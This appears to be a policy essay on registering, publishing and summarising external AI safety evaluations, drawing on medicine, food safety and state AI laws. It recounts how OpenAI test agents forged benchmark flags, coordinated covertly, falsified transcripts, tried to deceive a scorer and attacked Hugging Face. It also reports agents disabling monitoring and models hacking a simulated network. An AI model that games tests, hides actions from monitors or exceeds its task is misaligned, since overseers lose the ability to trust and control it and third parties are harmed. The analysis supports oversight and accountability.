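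A safety evaluator usually can't wait for the next model, because it needs to know whether the current one is dangerous. But an outsider testing an unreleased model has a similar advantage, because it can't run anything until the developer grants access. A plan dated before then is fairly trustworthy, and a register of grants would show when access began. The developer's own staff can't give the same assurance, because they have had the model all along. The protection is weaker if the evaluator has already tested the same company's earlier models. When Thomas and colleagues restricted their method to a single provider's models, it still stopped at least half of the rigged results, but some of the rest carried over.

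Medicine's rules also assume that a study's sponsor hopes to find an effect, as a drug company does. An AI developer hopes a test for dangerous abilities will find none, and a cursory test is very likely to produce that result. An evaluator could follow its registered plan exactly and find nothing because the plan called for only ten queries. The entry should therefore commit the evaluator to a minimum effort, for example by specifying the number of attempts and whether it will fine-tune the model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations researchers tested, and an evaluator could report that number with its results.

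Medicine's one-year deadline would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a report on the first model a year later would come too late for most of its users. Results of pre-release tests could instead be due on launch day, with a fuller report a month or two later. Registering a study would also have to be quick. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI research venues should require preregistration, but acknowledges that it can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress. Apollo had only three days with Astra and could hardly have spared one for paperwork. Evaluators who reuse their tests could register a standard plan once and add a few lines for each new model.

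A team may also run thousands of tests in a week, and nobody would read a register that listed them all. One entry for each question about each model seems about right. Carro and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep a versioned record through repeated rounds of testing, and decide at the start which tests to use during development and which to save for the final model. Such a record would help honest evaluators who have to drop a test, because a dated note of the reason would distinguish a flawed test, like the biology test that OpenAI retired, from one that a developer dropped over an embarrassing score.

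Some good safety work cannot have a threshold. METR did not know what it would find when it began reading transcripts after the Hugging Face break-in. Its register entry could have given the question and dates and described the study as exploratory.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. If an entry names an unreleased model, rivals learn that it exists and roughly when to expect it. If the entry includes the test questions, the developer could train the model to pass. As with sensitive details of grants, a regulator could hold the full plan and publish it later, once the model comes out. EFSA does much the same with companies' notices. In the meantime, the evaluator could publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from the plan. The hash does not disclose the plan, but it will no longer match if anyone edits the text. An evaluator could still cheat by depositing five plans and later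 revealing only the one that worked. To prevent this, the register would have to show how many sealed entries each evaluator has and eventually open them all.

Copying the food rule exactly would leave a large gap, because developers may use a model internally for months or never release it. Sealed entries should open on a fixed date, perhaps a year after the study ends, even if the model has not been released. A developer with a good reason could apply for an extension, as drug companies do.

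Enforcement would be difficult in the United States, where developers don't need approval to release a model, so regulators have no application to hold up. The nearest substitute is California's transparency report. Legislators could require it to list every registered study of the model and explain why any study has no results. Journals and conferences could also refuse unregistered studies, as many medical journals began to do in the early 2000s, but this would not affect evaluators who publish only on their own websites.

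Compulsory registration would suit independent researchers least. If a university team had to publicly announce its plan to test a released model from an ordinary account, the developer could suspend the account before the team finished.

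## Does publication change what developers do?

A developer can ignore a published study unless someone reads it, compares it with what the developer has said or promised, and has the power to impose consequences if the two don't match. The fullest test of this so far is an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It produced a detailed public report, but OpenAI and the states had begun much of their response to the attack before the report came out.

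### Who can impose a cost

A state attorney general is probably the strongest candidate to hold developers to their published claims, because the office can demand the documents behind a claim and sue if they contradict it. Its likely weakness is technical expertise, since its lawyers enforce all of the state's consumer laws and may have no one who can judge whether three days of testing supports a company's conclusion. Courts can order a company to change, but only after someone sues.

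Business customers can refuse to buy, or make outside testing a condition of the contract. This works only if they can compare one developer's studies with another's, which is often impossible. Investors may sell if a study points to lawsuits or a delayed launch, but they have less reason to care about risks to other people.

Employees are the best placed to notice a developer's false claim, and some have legal protection if they report it. In Illinois, a developer may not punish staff who work on serious safety incidents for telling the state that the developer has broken the law. Journalists have no formal power, but they can compare a developer's account with that of outside investigators. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* compared the outside investigators' 91 pages on the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's own 38. OpenAI's report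 covered the whole two months of misbehaviour in less depth, while the outside investigators looked closely at little more than a week.

### Penalties, false statements and unredacted copies

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue under the AI law, so an evaluator cannot sue under it when a developer distorts their findings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the figures for Illinois.

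The Illinois General Assembly lists what a large developer can be fined for: failing to publish a required document, making a banned false statement, skipping the annual audit, failing to report a critical safety incident, or breaking its own safety framework. Large developers all have annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer might worry more about the documents a lawsuit would force it to hand over than about the fine.

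The ban on false statements prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule covers a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. California and New York have similar bans.

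A developer could well break this rule if its system card reported "no serious findings" after an evaluator had found a way to get weapons instructions from the model. Leaving the evaluator out of the card altogether would be much harder to challenge, because the ban covers only statements. The narrow definition of catastrophic risk also leaves many false claims about smaller harms outside the ban.

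Illinois requires developers to keep redacted material for at least five years and, as far as secrecy allows, to describe and justify each redaction. However, the Act entitles the state only to the redacted audit report. To see the rest, the attorney general would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit. If the state obtains an unredacted copy, journalists cannot get it through a public records request.

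New York and Illinois have not enforced their laws because neither is in force yet. California's law is in force, but the state relied on older law when it sued OpenAI in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. Neither claim depends on the risk being catastrophic. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

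### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of data called a flag. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened when agents got stuck on these impossible tasks.

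Some agents discovered they could leave each other messages in the system from which they downloaded software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to forge the flags. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI realised only days later that its own tests were the source.

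OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Eight days later it agreed terms with METR for a study by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They would answer seven questions about which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI requested the seventh question, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The last exclusion made the report less useful for accountability, because readers could not use it to judge the fixes.

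OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but the work took three visits and six days because the first sets of data were incomplete. The team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI selected, and received about 200 more when it asked for a broader picture. The full message board arrived late on the last day. METR then proposed a much wider data request but offered to go ahead without it, and OpenAI chose to go ahead because collecting the data would have taken too long.

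On the second visit, the team measured how much it was missing. It sampled 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. After reading a draft that described the gap, OpenAI collected about 1,200 transcripts using a simple search and invited the team back. This time the team found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages, and estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

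The extra data changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes, all apparently small tests. If the team had stopped after the two days OpenAI first offered, its report would have missed this and relied on records that were less trustworthy than the team knew.

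Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The team therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the team was slow to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. Wijk called them "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. The team also could not rule out that the agents had lied. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks this will probably change with future models.

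OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some numbers and details of how it trained the main model. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of the report that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

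The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admit that they had the next investigation in mind, since a report that was too harsh on OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. A commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, argued that it should not be called independent because OpenAI had editorial control.

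The comment seems to overstate OpenAI's control. A company with full control would be unlikely to publish an account of 700 of its agents attacking another business, and the team says it stands by its substantive claims. But the comment is right about tone and emphasis, because outsiders cannot see what the drafts said before OpenAI gave feedback on them.

The report did improve public knowledge of the attack. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test, but most appeared from the transcripts to care more about how the scorer worked. This matters for designing future tests because hiding the answers would not have removed the main motive.

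### Effects of the report and effects of the attack

METR published its report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. Much of the official response had already begun. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a coalition of states sent a letter earlier that month and that OpenAI promised the previous week to slow its model development. The Iowa Attorney General, whose state joined the coalition, said it considered OpenAI's products an imminent risk. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena two days before METR's report.

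| Date in 2026 | What happened | Could METR's publication have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-August | A coalition of states writes a letter about the attack | No |
| Week of 17 August | OpenAI says it will slow model development and overhaul its research systems | No, but OpenAI had read drafts |
| 24 August | Alabama announces its subpoena | No |
| 26 August | OpenAI reports on the attack and describes stronger safeguards | No, but the investigation informed OpenAI's report |
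| Early September | California announces a formal investigation | Possibly |
| September | A bipartisan group of attorneys general asks Congress to regulate large AI models | Possibly, along with other incidents |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | Possibly |
| 16 November | California sues | Perhaps in part |

OpenAI's safeguards included more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The attack alone gave it ample reason to adopt them. The investigators may also have influenced the company, but if so, it was through the several private drafts it had received by the middle of August rather than through publication. Something similar happened after METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received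 61 pages and said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, while the public got a broad summary and the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may not have needed the report either. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO story. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the September subpoena as part of an inquiry into several incidents involving OpenAI's models.

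The lawsuit does use published material. Its figure of about 700 attacking agents matches METR's and probably came from METR, though the state could have obtained it from OpenAI. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites two of OpenAI's later disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that some of its internal agents were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

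According to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Because OpenAI had published a count, the state could use its legal powers to check it. METR could not have made the comparison because its terms excluded other incidents.

Even a subpoena may not make a developer disclose everything. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the company has not answered detailed questions, so the scale of the problem remains unclear.

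OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It cited the technical and independent reports it had published as evidence of its openness. Both sides now use publication to support their case. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count far more violations, but having to change its practices and surrender profits could still matter more to OpenAI.

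A lawyer at another developer might conclude from the case that publishing less is safer. This is a serious drawback of suing a company partly over what it disclosed voluntarily. The remedy is to require the same disclosures from every developer, so that a company gains nothing by keeping quiet.

Legislators have used the attack to argue for this. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he could not be sure the incident was unprecedented because reporting such events was still voluntary. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan proposal for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered research into a "kill switch" for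 rogue agents. None of these steps depends on the details METR uncovered, and most would make sense to someone who knew only that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company.

### Restaurant grades, heart surgery and tap water

One AI case cannot show what publication does in general. The best-known evidence from another field comes from Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to post where customers could see them. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California. All three steps to accountability were easy here, because diners could read the grade at the door, compare it with a neighboring restaurant's, and eat elsewhere.

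*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the fall in illness using more hospital data and records of the illnesses that doctors must report by law. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began. Hospital admissions were therefore unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. Other Southern Californian counties showed the same apparent effect without having changed their grading.

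The re-examination leaves little reason to believe the 20% figure. The grades may still have made restaurants cleaner, since the re-examination mainly concerned illness. But the higher scores are weak evidence of that, because inspectors may be tempted to give a restaurant the last point it needs for an A. A developer could likewise get better results from its external studies every year without its models becoming safer.

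Publication can also do harm. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that hospitals and surgeons treated healthier patients after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, and that sicker patients did worse. A developer that expected every result to be published might similarly choose evaluators whose tests its models were likely to pass.

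More encouraging evidence comes from Massachusetts, where larger water companies had to start mailing customers an annual water-quality report. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, estimated that the requirement reduced these companies' violations of drinking-water standards by 30–44%. Households usually can't switch water suppliers, so embarrassment or political pressure may have been enough to cause the drop. This is a better parallel for AI than restaurants are, because few people will choose a chatbot by comparing safety reports. But most external AI studies lack the precise line between passing and failing that water standards provide.

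### Trust but verify

California's "trust but verify" approach comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The state therefore trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies verify what the companies say, and the evidence helps legislators write better rules later. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

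The argument is reasonable, but SB 53 provides much more for trust than for verification. It requires frameworks and summaries but doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them. In the OpenAI case, California had to use its general investigative powers, and did so only after Hugging Face had discovered an attack. The Carnegie report itself says that California needs a stronger evaluation system and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

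Critics argue that compulsory studies invite minimal compliance. A developer that has to commission a study can choose a narrow question, give the evaluator the least access the law allows, and publish a result that looks reassuring. It might also drop a more ambitious voluntary study, since the required one already lets it say that outsiders have examined its work. METR's team got its third visit because OpenAI chose to keep cooperating, and a company that was only complying with a law might have stopped after two days.

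When companies decide for themselves whether a disclosure rule applies to them, outsiders cannot tell a company that is exempt from one that is ignoring the rule. New York City has already had this problem with a law on software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers who use such software must have it audited for bias every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its software counts.

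Illinois largely avoids that gap. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and can face a penalty of $1,000 a day if it doesn't. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Once the audit duty begins in 2028, anyone will be able to check which of those companies have published an audit, though they will still have to read the audits to find out whether the auditors checked anything difficult.

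## What should a plain-language summary say, and do readers understand it?

Few people will read those audits, or any other full report on an AI model, because the reports are long and written for specialists. In December 2026 AISI, the British government's testing institute, published a technical report on OpenAI models that had broken into a simulated company network. Readers need to know what a domain controller is, and why it matters that a Windows feature called Credential Guard was off, to follow it. Most people with an opinion about the test probably got it from a few hundred words that someone else wrote.

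### Who relies on summaries

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could build itself without human control. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the warning drew on AISI research into the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete alone. AISI first found that this length was doubling every eight months, and later that it was doubling in under five. Hacking is very different from AI building itself, so a committee member would need to know what AISI had measured to judge how well the figure supported the warning.

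Business customers also act on short summaries. After AISI's December test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A company that reconsiders its security budget because of this advice is relying on a summary of a summary. Voters are usually even further removed from the original, since they depend on journalists who may have had an hour to read it.

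These readers face different decisions. A legislator wants to know whether the law should change, while a business wants to know whether its network is at risk. Most summaries would be better if their writers first settled which decision the summary will inform, and for whom. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the institute's French counterpart gives evaluators the same advice about their work.

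### What the law asks of a summary

From 2028, each audit that Illinois requires developers to publish must come with a "high-level summary", but the state's General Assembly did not define that phrase. "High-level" refers only to how much detail a text contains, so a developer could comply by publishing two paragraphs of legal and technical jargon.

The Act separately requires machine-readable summaries in transparency reports, but this won't help readers, because a data file can contain sentences that nobody outside the company understands. The Act requires plain language in one place. When a developer reports a critical safety incident to the state, it must include "a short and plain statement" of what happened, but these reports are exempt from public records requests.

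European drug law is much more specific. Under the EU Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014), the company or university that sponsors a drug trial must submit a summary for laypeople to a public database, normally within a year of the trial's end and whatever the result. An annex lists ten things the summary must cover. The sponsor must identify itself and the trial, and explain where, when and why the trial took place. It must describe the participants, including their number, ages and sexes and the rules for admitting them. It must also name the drugs, describe the side effects and how often they occurred, give the overall results and comment on them, mention any planned follow-up trials, and tell readers where to find more information.

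Most of this list would suit summaries of AI safety studies. The requirement to report side effects is especially useful because it stops a sponsor from leaving out the harms of a drug that worked. But the list has no separate item for how certain the results are, and none for what the sponsor removed.

There is little evidence on how well sponsors comply. The regulation began to apply only in January 2022, and sponsors could run older trials under the previous law for another three years. *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* reports that the quality of lay summaries still varies despite such mandates.

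A much larger check looked at summaries from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane has published plain-language summaries of more than 7,500 reviews, according to *Who can you trust?*, and has its own standard for what they should contain. *Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous* (Jelicic Kadic, Fidahic and colleagues, 2016) checked 1,738 summaries against the measurable parts of that standard and found that none met all of them. Writers followed the instruction to leave out details of how they had searched for studies 99% of the time, but were worst at following the instruction to rate the quality of the evidence. If Cochrane's volunteers and academics often fail to say how far to trust a result, AI developers with a product to sell will probably fail to say it too unless somebody checks.

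### Experiments on comprehension

Cochrane's summaries are also among the few that researchers have tested on readers in randomised trials. *Plain language summaries*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Santesso and colleagues that compared Cochrane's usual format with a more structured one giving results in numbers as well as words. Members of the public in five countries took part. Those who read the new format answered a median of three out of five questions correctly, compared with one for the old format, but readers of both versions poorly understood the summary's purpose. A summary of an AI safety study could fail in the same way if readers mistook a test of what a model can do for a prediction of what it will do, or for official approval of its release.

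Layout can make a large difference to how well readers understand a summary. In a small trial with professional readers, Rosenbaum and colleagues added a short table of the main findings to a medical review. With the table, 93% of readers correctly gave the risk for patients without the treatment, compared with 44% of those who had only the text. For patients with the treatment, the figures were 87% and 11%. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* covers five trials of this kind, and two of them found no significant difference between formats. A table doesn't always help, then, but including one takes little effort.

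Wording seems to matter less than one might expect. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports two trials with students and patients in Split, Croatia. In one, 91 people read results worded either positively or negatively, such as "90 in 100 patients recovered" or "10 in 100 did not." The researchers found no difference in how well people understood the summary or how effective they thought the treatment was. In the other, 245 people understood percentages and frequencies equally well. A trial of 91 people could miss a modest effect, so the first result is weak evidence that framing never matters.

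Readers' preferences are a poor guide to what they understand. *Comparison of blogshots with plain language summaries of Cochrane systematic reviews* found that focus groups of patients, doctors and medical students wanted short summaries with fewer numbers. In the randomised trial that followed, 115 people saw a "blogshot", a brief format for sharing results online, and 123 saw a standard summary. There was no overall difference in how much they liked them. Although the focus groups wanted fewer numbers, Santesso's more successful format had added them. A developer that asks users which summary they prefer might well choose one they learn less from.

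A summary must also be easy enough to read. Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) note in *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries* that current summaries often exceed the reading level recommended for the general public. But the easiest text may not be the best. In a trial by Silvagnoli and colleagues, which the systematic review also covers, readers preferred summaries written for a reading age of 14 to 17 over both simpler and harder ones.

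### Spin

An easy-to-read summary can still mislead people. Medical researchers use "spin" for writing that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, such as by leading with a minor measure that improved when the main one did not. Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, examined 72 trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts, the short summaries that most doctors read first.

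Spin also affects laypeople. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories* (2019), Boutron and colleagues gave 900 patients and carers a news story about a drug study, either with its spin or rewritten to remove it. People who read the spun versions rated the treatment's likely benefit 1.7 to 2.3 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was at least as large for late-stage trials as for experiments on animals or cells.

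These results are consistent with the Croatian trial on framing. A reader who learns that 90 patients in 100 recovered can work out that ten did not, so the positive and negative framings contain the same information. Spin, however, hides or plays down facts the reader cannot work out. For summaries of AI safety studies, a rule about missing facts should therefore do more good than a rule about tone.

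The first summary matters most, because later writers copy it. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz et al., 2012) found spin in 47% of 70 press releases about medical trials. A release was far more likely to contain spin if the scientists had already put it in their abstract. Reporters and press officers also exaggerate, but much of the distortion began with the researchers.

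### The case against making companies disclose

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would regard most of this as wasted effort. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that laws requiring companies to inform ordinary people rarely work, whether the subject is mortgages, privacy or surgery. Disclosures tend to be too long to absorb, and there are too many to read even if each were short. Many readers lack the literacy or background knowledge to use what they read, and others would rather have advice than information. They argue that simplifying does not solve the problem, because the choice remains complex and a short text has to leave out things that matter to it. Legislators like disclosure anyway because it costs the state almost nothing and hardly anyone opposes it, so it can be adopted instead of rules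 that would protect people better.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. Ordinary chatbot users would probably open summaries of AI safety studies little more often, since they have less reason to read them than a borrower has to read the terms of a mortgage.

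Supporters of disclosure usually argue that most people don't need to read published information themselves because intermediaries read it for them, as researchers have done with the records of drug companies' payments to doctors. Journalists, insurers, security agencies and corporate buyers could do the same for AI. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) write in *Full Disclosure* that people also use published information when it reaches them as part of a decision they already have to make. A company choosing an AI supplier already has to compare bids, so a safety summary in each bid has a fair chance of being useful.

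This reply is mostly right, but it weakens the case for a summary aimed at voters. Specialist intermediaries want the full report and the data, and a simplified version only slows them down. The summary is most needed by readers between voters and specialists, such as a reporter with a deadline, a legislator's assistant or a purchasing manager. They are competent and have some reason to care, but they will not read a technical report on Windows networks. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism also applies to intermediaries, who can leave things out or get them wrong. The coverage of AISI's December test has examples of both.

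### A worked example

AISI's test, called Zero Energy, simulated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The models had to take over its research systems by recovering an administrator's scrambled password. AISI gave them this goal and no other help. The following summary is invented, but everything in it is true:

> The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls, and the institute had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

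A reasonable reader would conclude that anyone with an OpenAI account and $168 can now hack a well-protected company. The test did not establish this. Suppose the summary continued:

> The institute tested the models without the protections against hacking that OpenAI applies to its public products. No security staff were monitoring or defending the network. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. The test therefore does not show whether a customer could use these models to break into a real company, or whether a security team would catch them. It also does not show the most that the models can do, since they might do better with a larger budget, better tools or human guidance.

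The longer version is still under 200 words, and each condition rules out a different mistake.

| Test condition | What a reader may conclude without it | What the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Anyone with an account can do this | The models have the ability; the test did not measure how well the safeguards block it |
| No active defenders | The models could attack a real company unnoticed | The models can get past automated controls; nobody tested them against a security team |
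| Extra starting access | The models can break in from the internet | The models can take over the network once they can reach its internal systems |

The third condition takes the most explaining. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a mistake in the network's router that let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately next time.

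Even the longer summary omits conditions that Help Net Security lists: security features that AISI had turned off for technical reasons, software updates that stopped before September 2026, and the lack of any cloud services. A security manager comparing Zero Energy with a real network would want to know all of these, but a legislator would probably reach the same conclusion without them. It seems fair for a summary to include only the conditions that would change its reader's conclusion, provided that it links to the rest.

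Caveats can also mislead, because a reader who remembers only that the safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network might decide that the result means little. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also reports his point that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh expects models with similar abilities and public weights in 2027, and OpenAI's safeguards will not protect anyone from those. The longer summary therefore ends by warning that the models might do better.

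A summary should also state the uncertainty in a perfect score. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote for Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends giving a range with almost every result. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, but its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. A model that scored 87 might therefore be no better. The range hardly changes the conclusion for Zero Energy, since a 78% success rate would be alarming enough, but many safety results are much less clear-cut.

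### Who should write it?

Developers, evaluators and third parties emphasised different things in their accounts of these models. OpenAI reported in *path to astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful because AISI had left the safeguards out of its test, but 8.5% of the requests still got through, and OpenAI chose the test requests. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that OpenAI had since tightened the safeguards and added vetting for people who want broader access.

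Evaluators tend to give more detail about ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, breaks down results by difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. OpenAI's system card had given only a total and a note that no attack had succeeded on a fully hardened target. Three months later, AISI found that Astra could take over a network that AISI also called hardened. The targets were different, so these results do not conflict, but someone who had read in September that Astra could not break into hardened systems would have been badly misinformed by December. A summary should describe the target as well as label it.

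The opening of the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the result and states that the safeguards were off. It does not mention the lack of defenders or the extra access, both of which AISI disclosed elsewhere. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* also mentioned the safeguards but not the other two conditions. One article proves little, but it fits the medical finding that later writers copy the first summary, including its omissions.

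Other outlets made different mistakes. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) kept all three conditions, but its headline gave the time of the fastest run rather than the median of 15.4 hours. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explained the extra access well but called the network "weakly defended", AISI's phrase for a much easier test in April. Thesis9 criticised coverage that compared the model's five hours with five months of human work, because the humans had been building the network, not attacking it.

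The evaluator should write the summary, because it knows what it tested and has less to gain than the developer from a flattering account. But the evaluator may want to make a result sound dramatic, since attention helps attract funding. The developer should therefore be able to have factual errors corrected and publish a signed response beside the summary, but it should not edit the text. Illinois makes the mistake of letting developers write the audit summaries they must publish.

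### A short list of required contents

The Canadian institute's minimum for what evaluators should report already includes the purpose of a test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. A public summary also needs to say what was removed and what the developer did afterwards. The table below gives an example summary, under eight headings, of a fictional study by Tern on whether Lark 5 helps novices plan a cyberattack.

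| Heading | What Tern might write |
|---|---|
| Question | Does Lark 5 help people with no training plan a cyberattack? |
| Access | We had 17 working days with two versions from before the launch, one without safeguards. We could ask questions and read the model's reasoning. |
| Finding | Twenty people who used the model scored 12% higher than 20 who did not. We had said in advance that 20% would be serious. |
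| Uncertainty | The real effect could be anywhere from slightly harmful to 27% higher, so we cannot rule out a serious one. |
| Not tested | We did not test skilled attackers or retrain the model. Larkfield refused permission to retrain it. |
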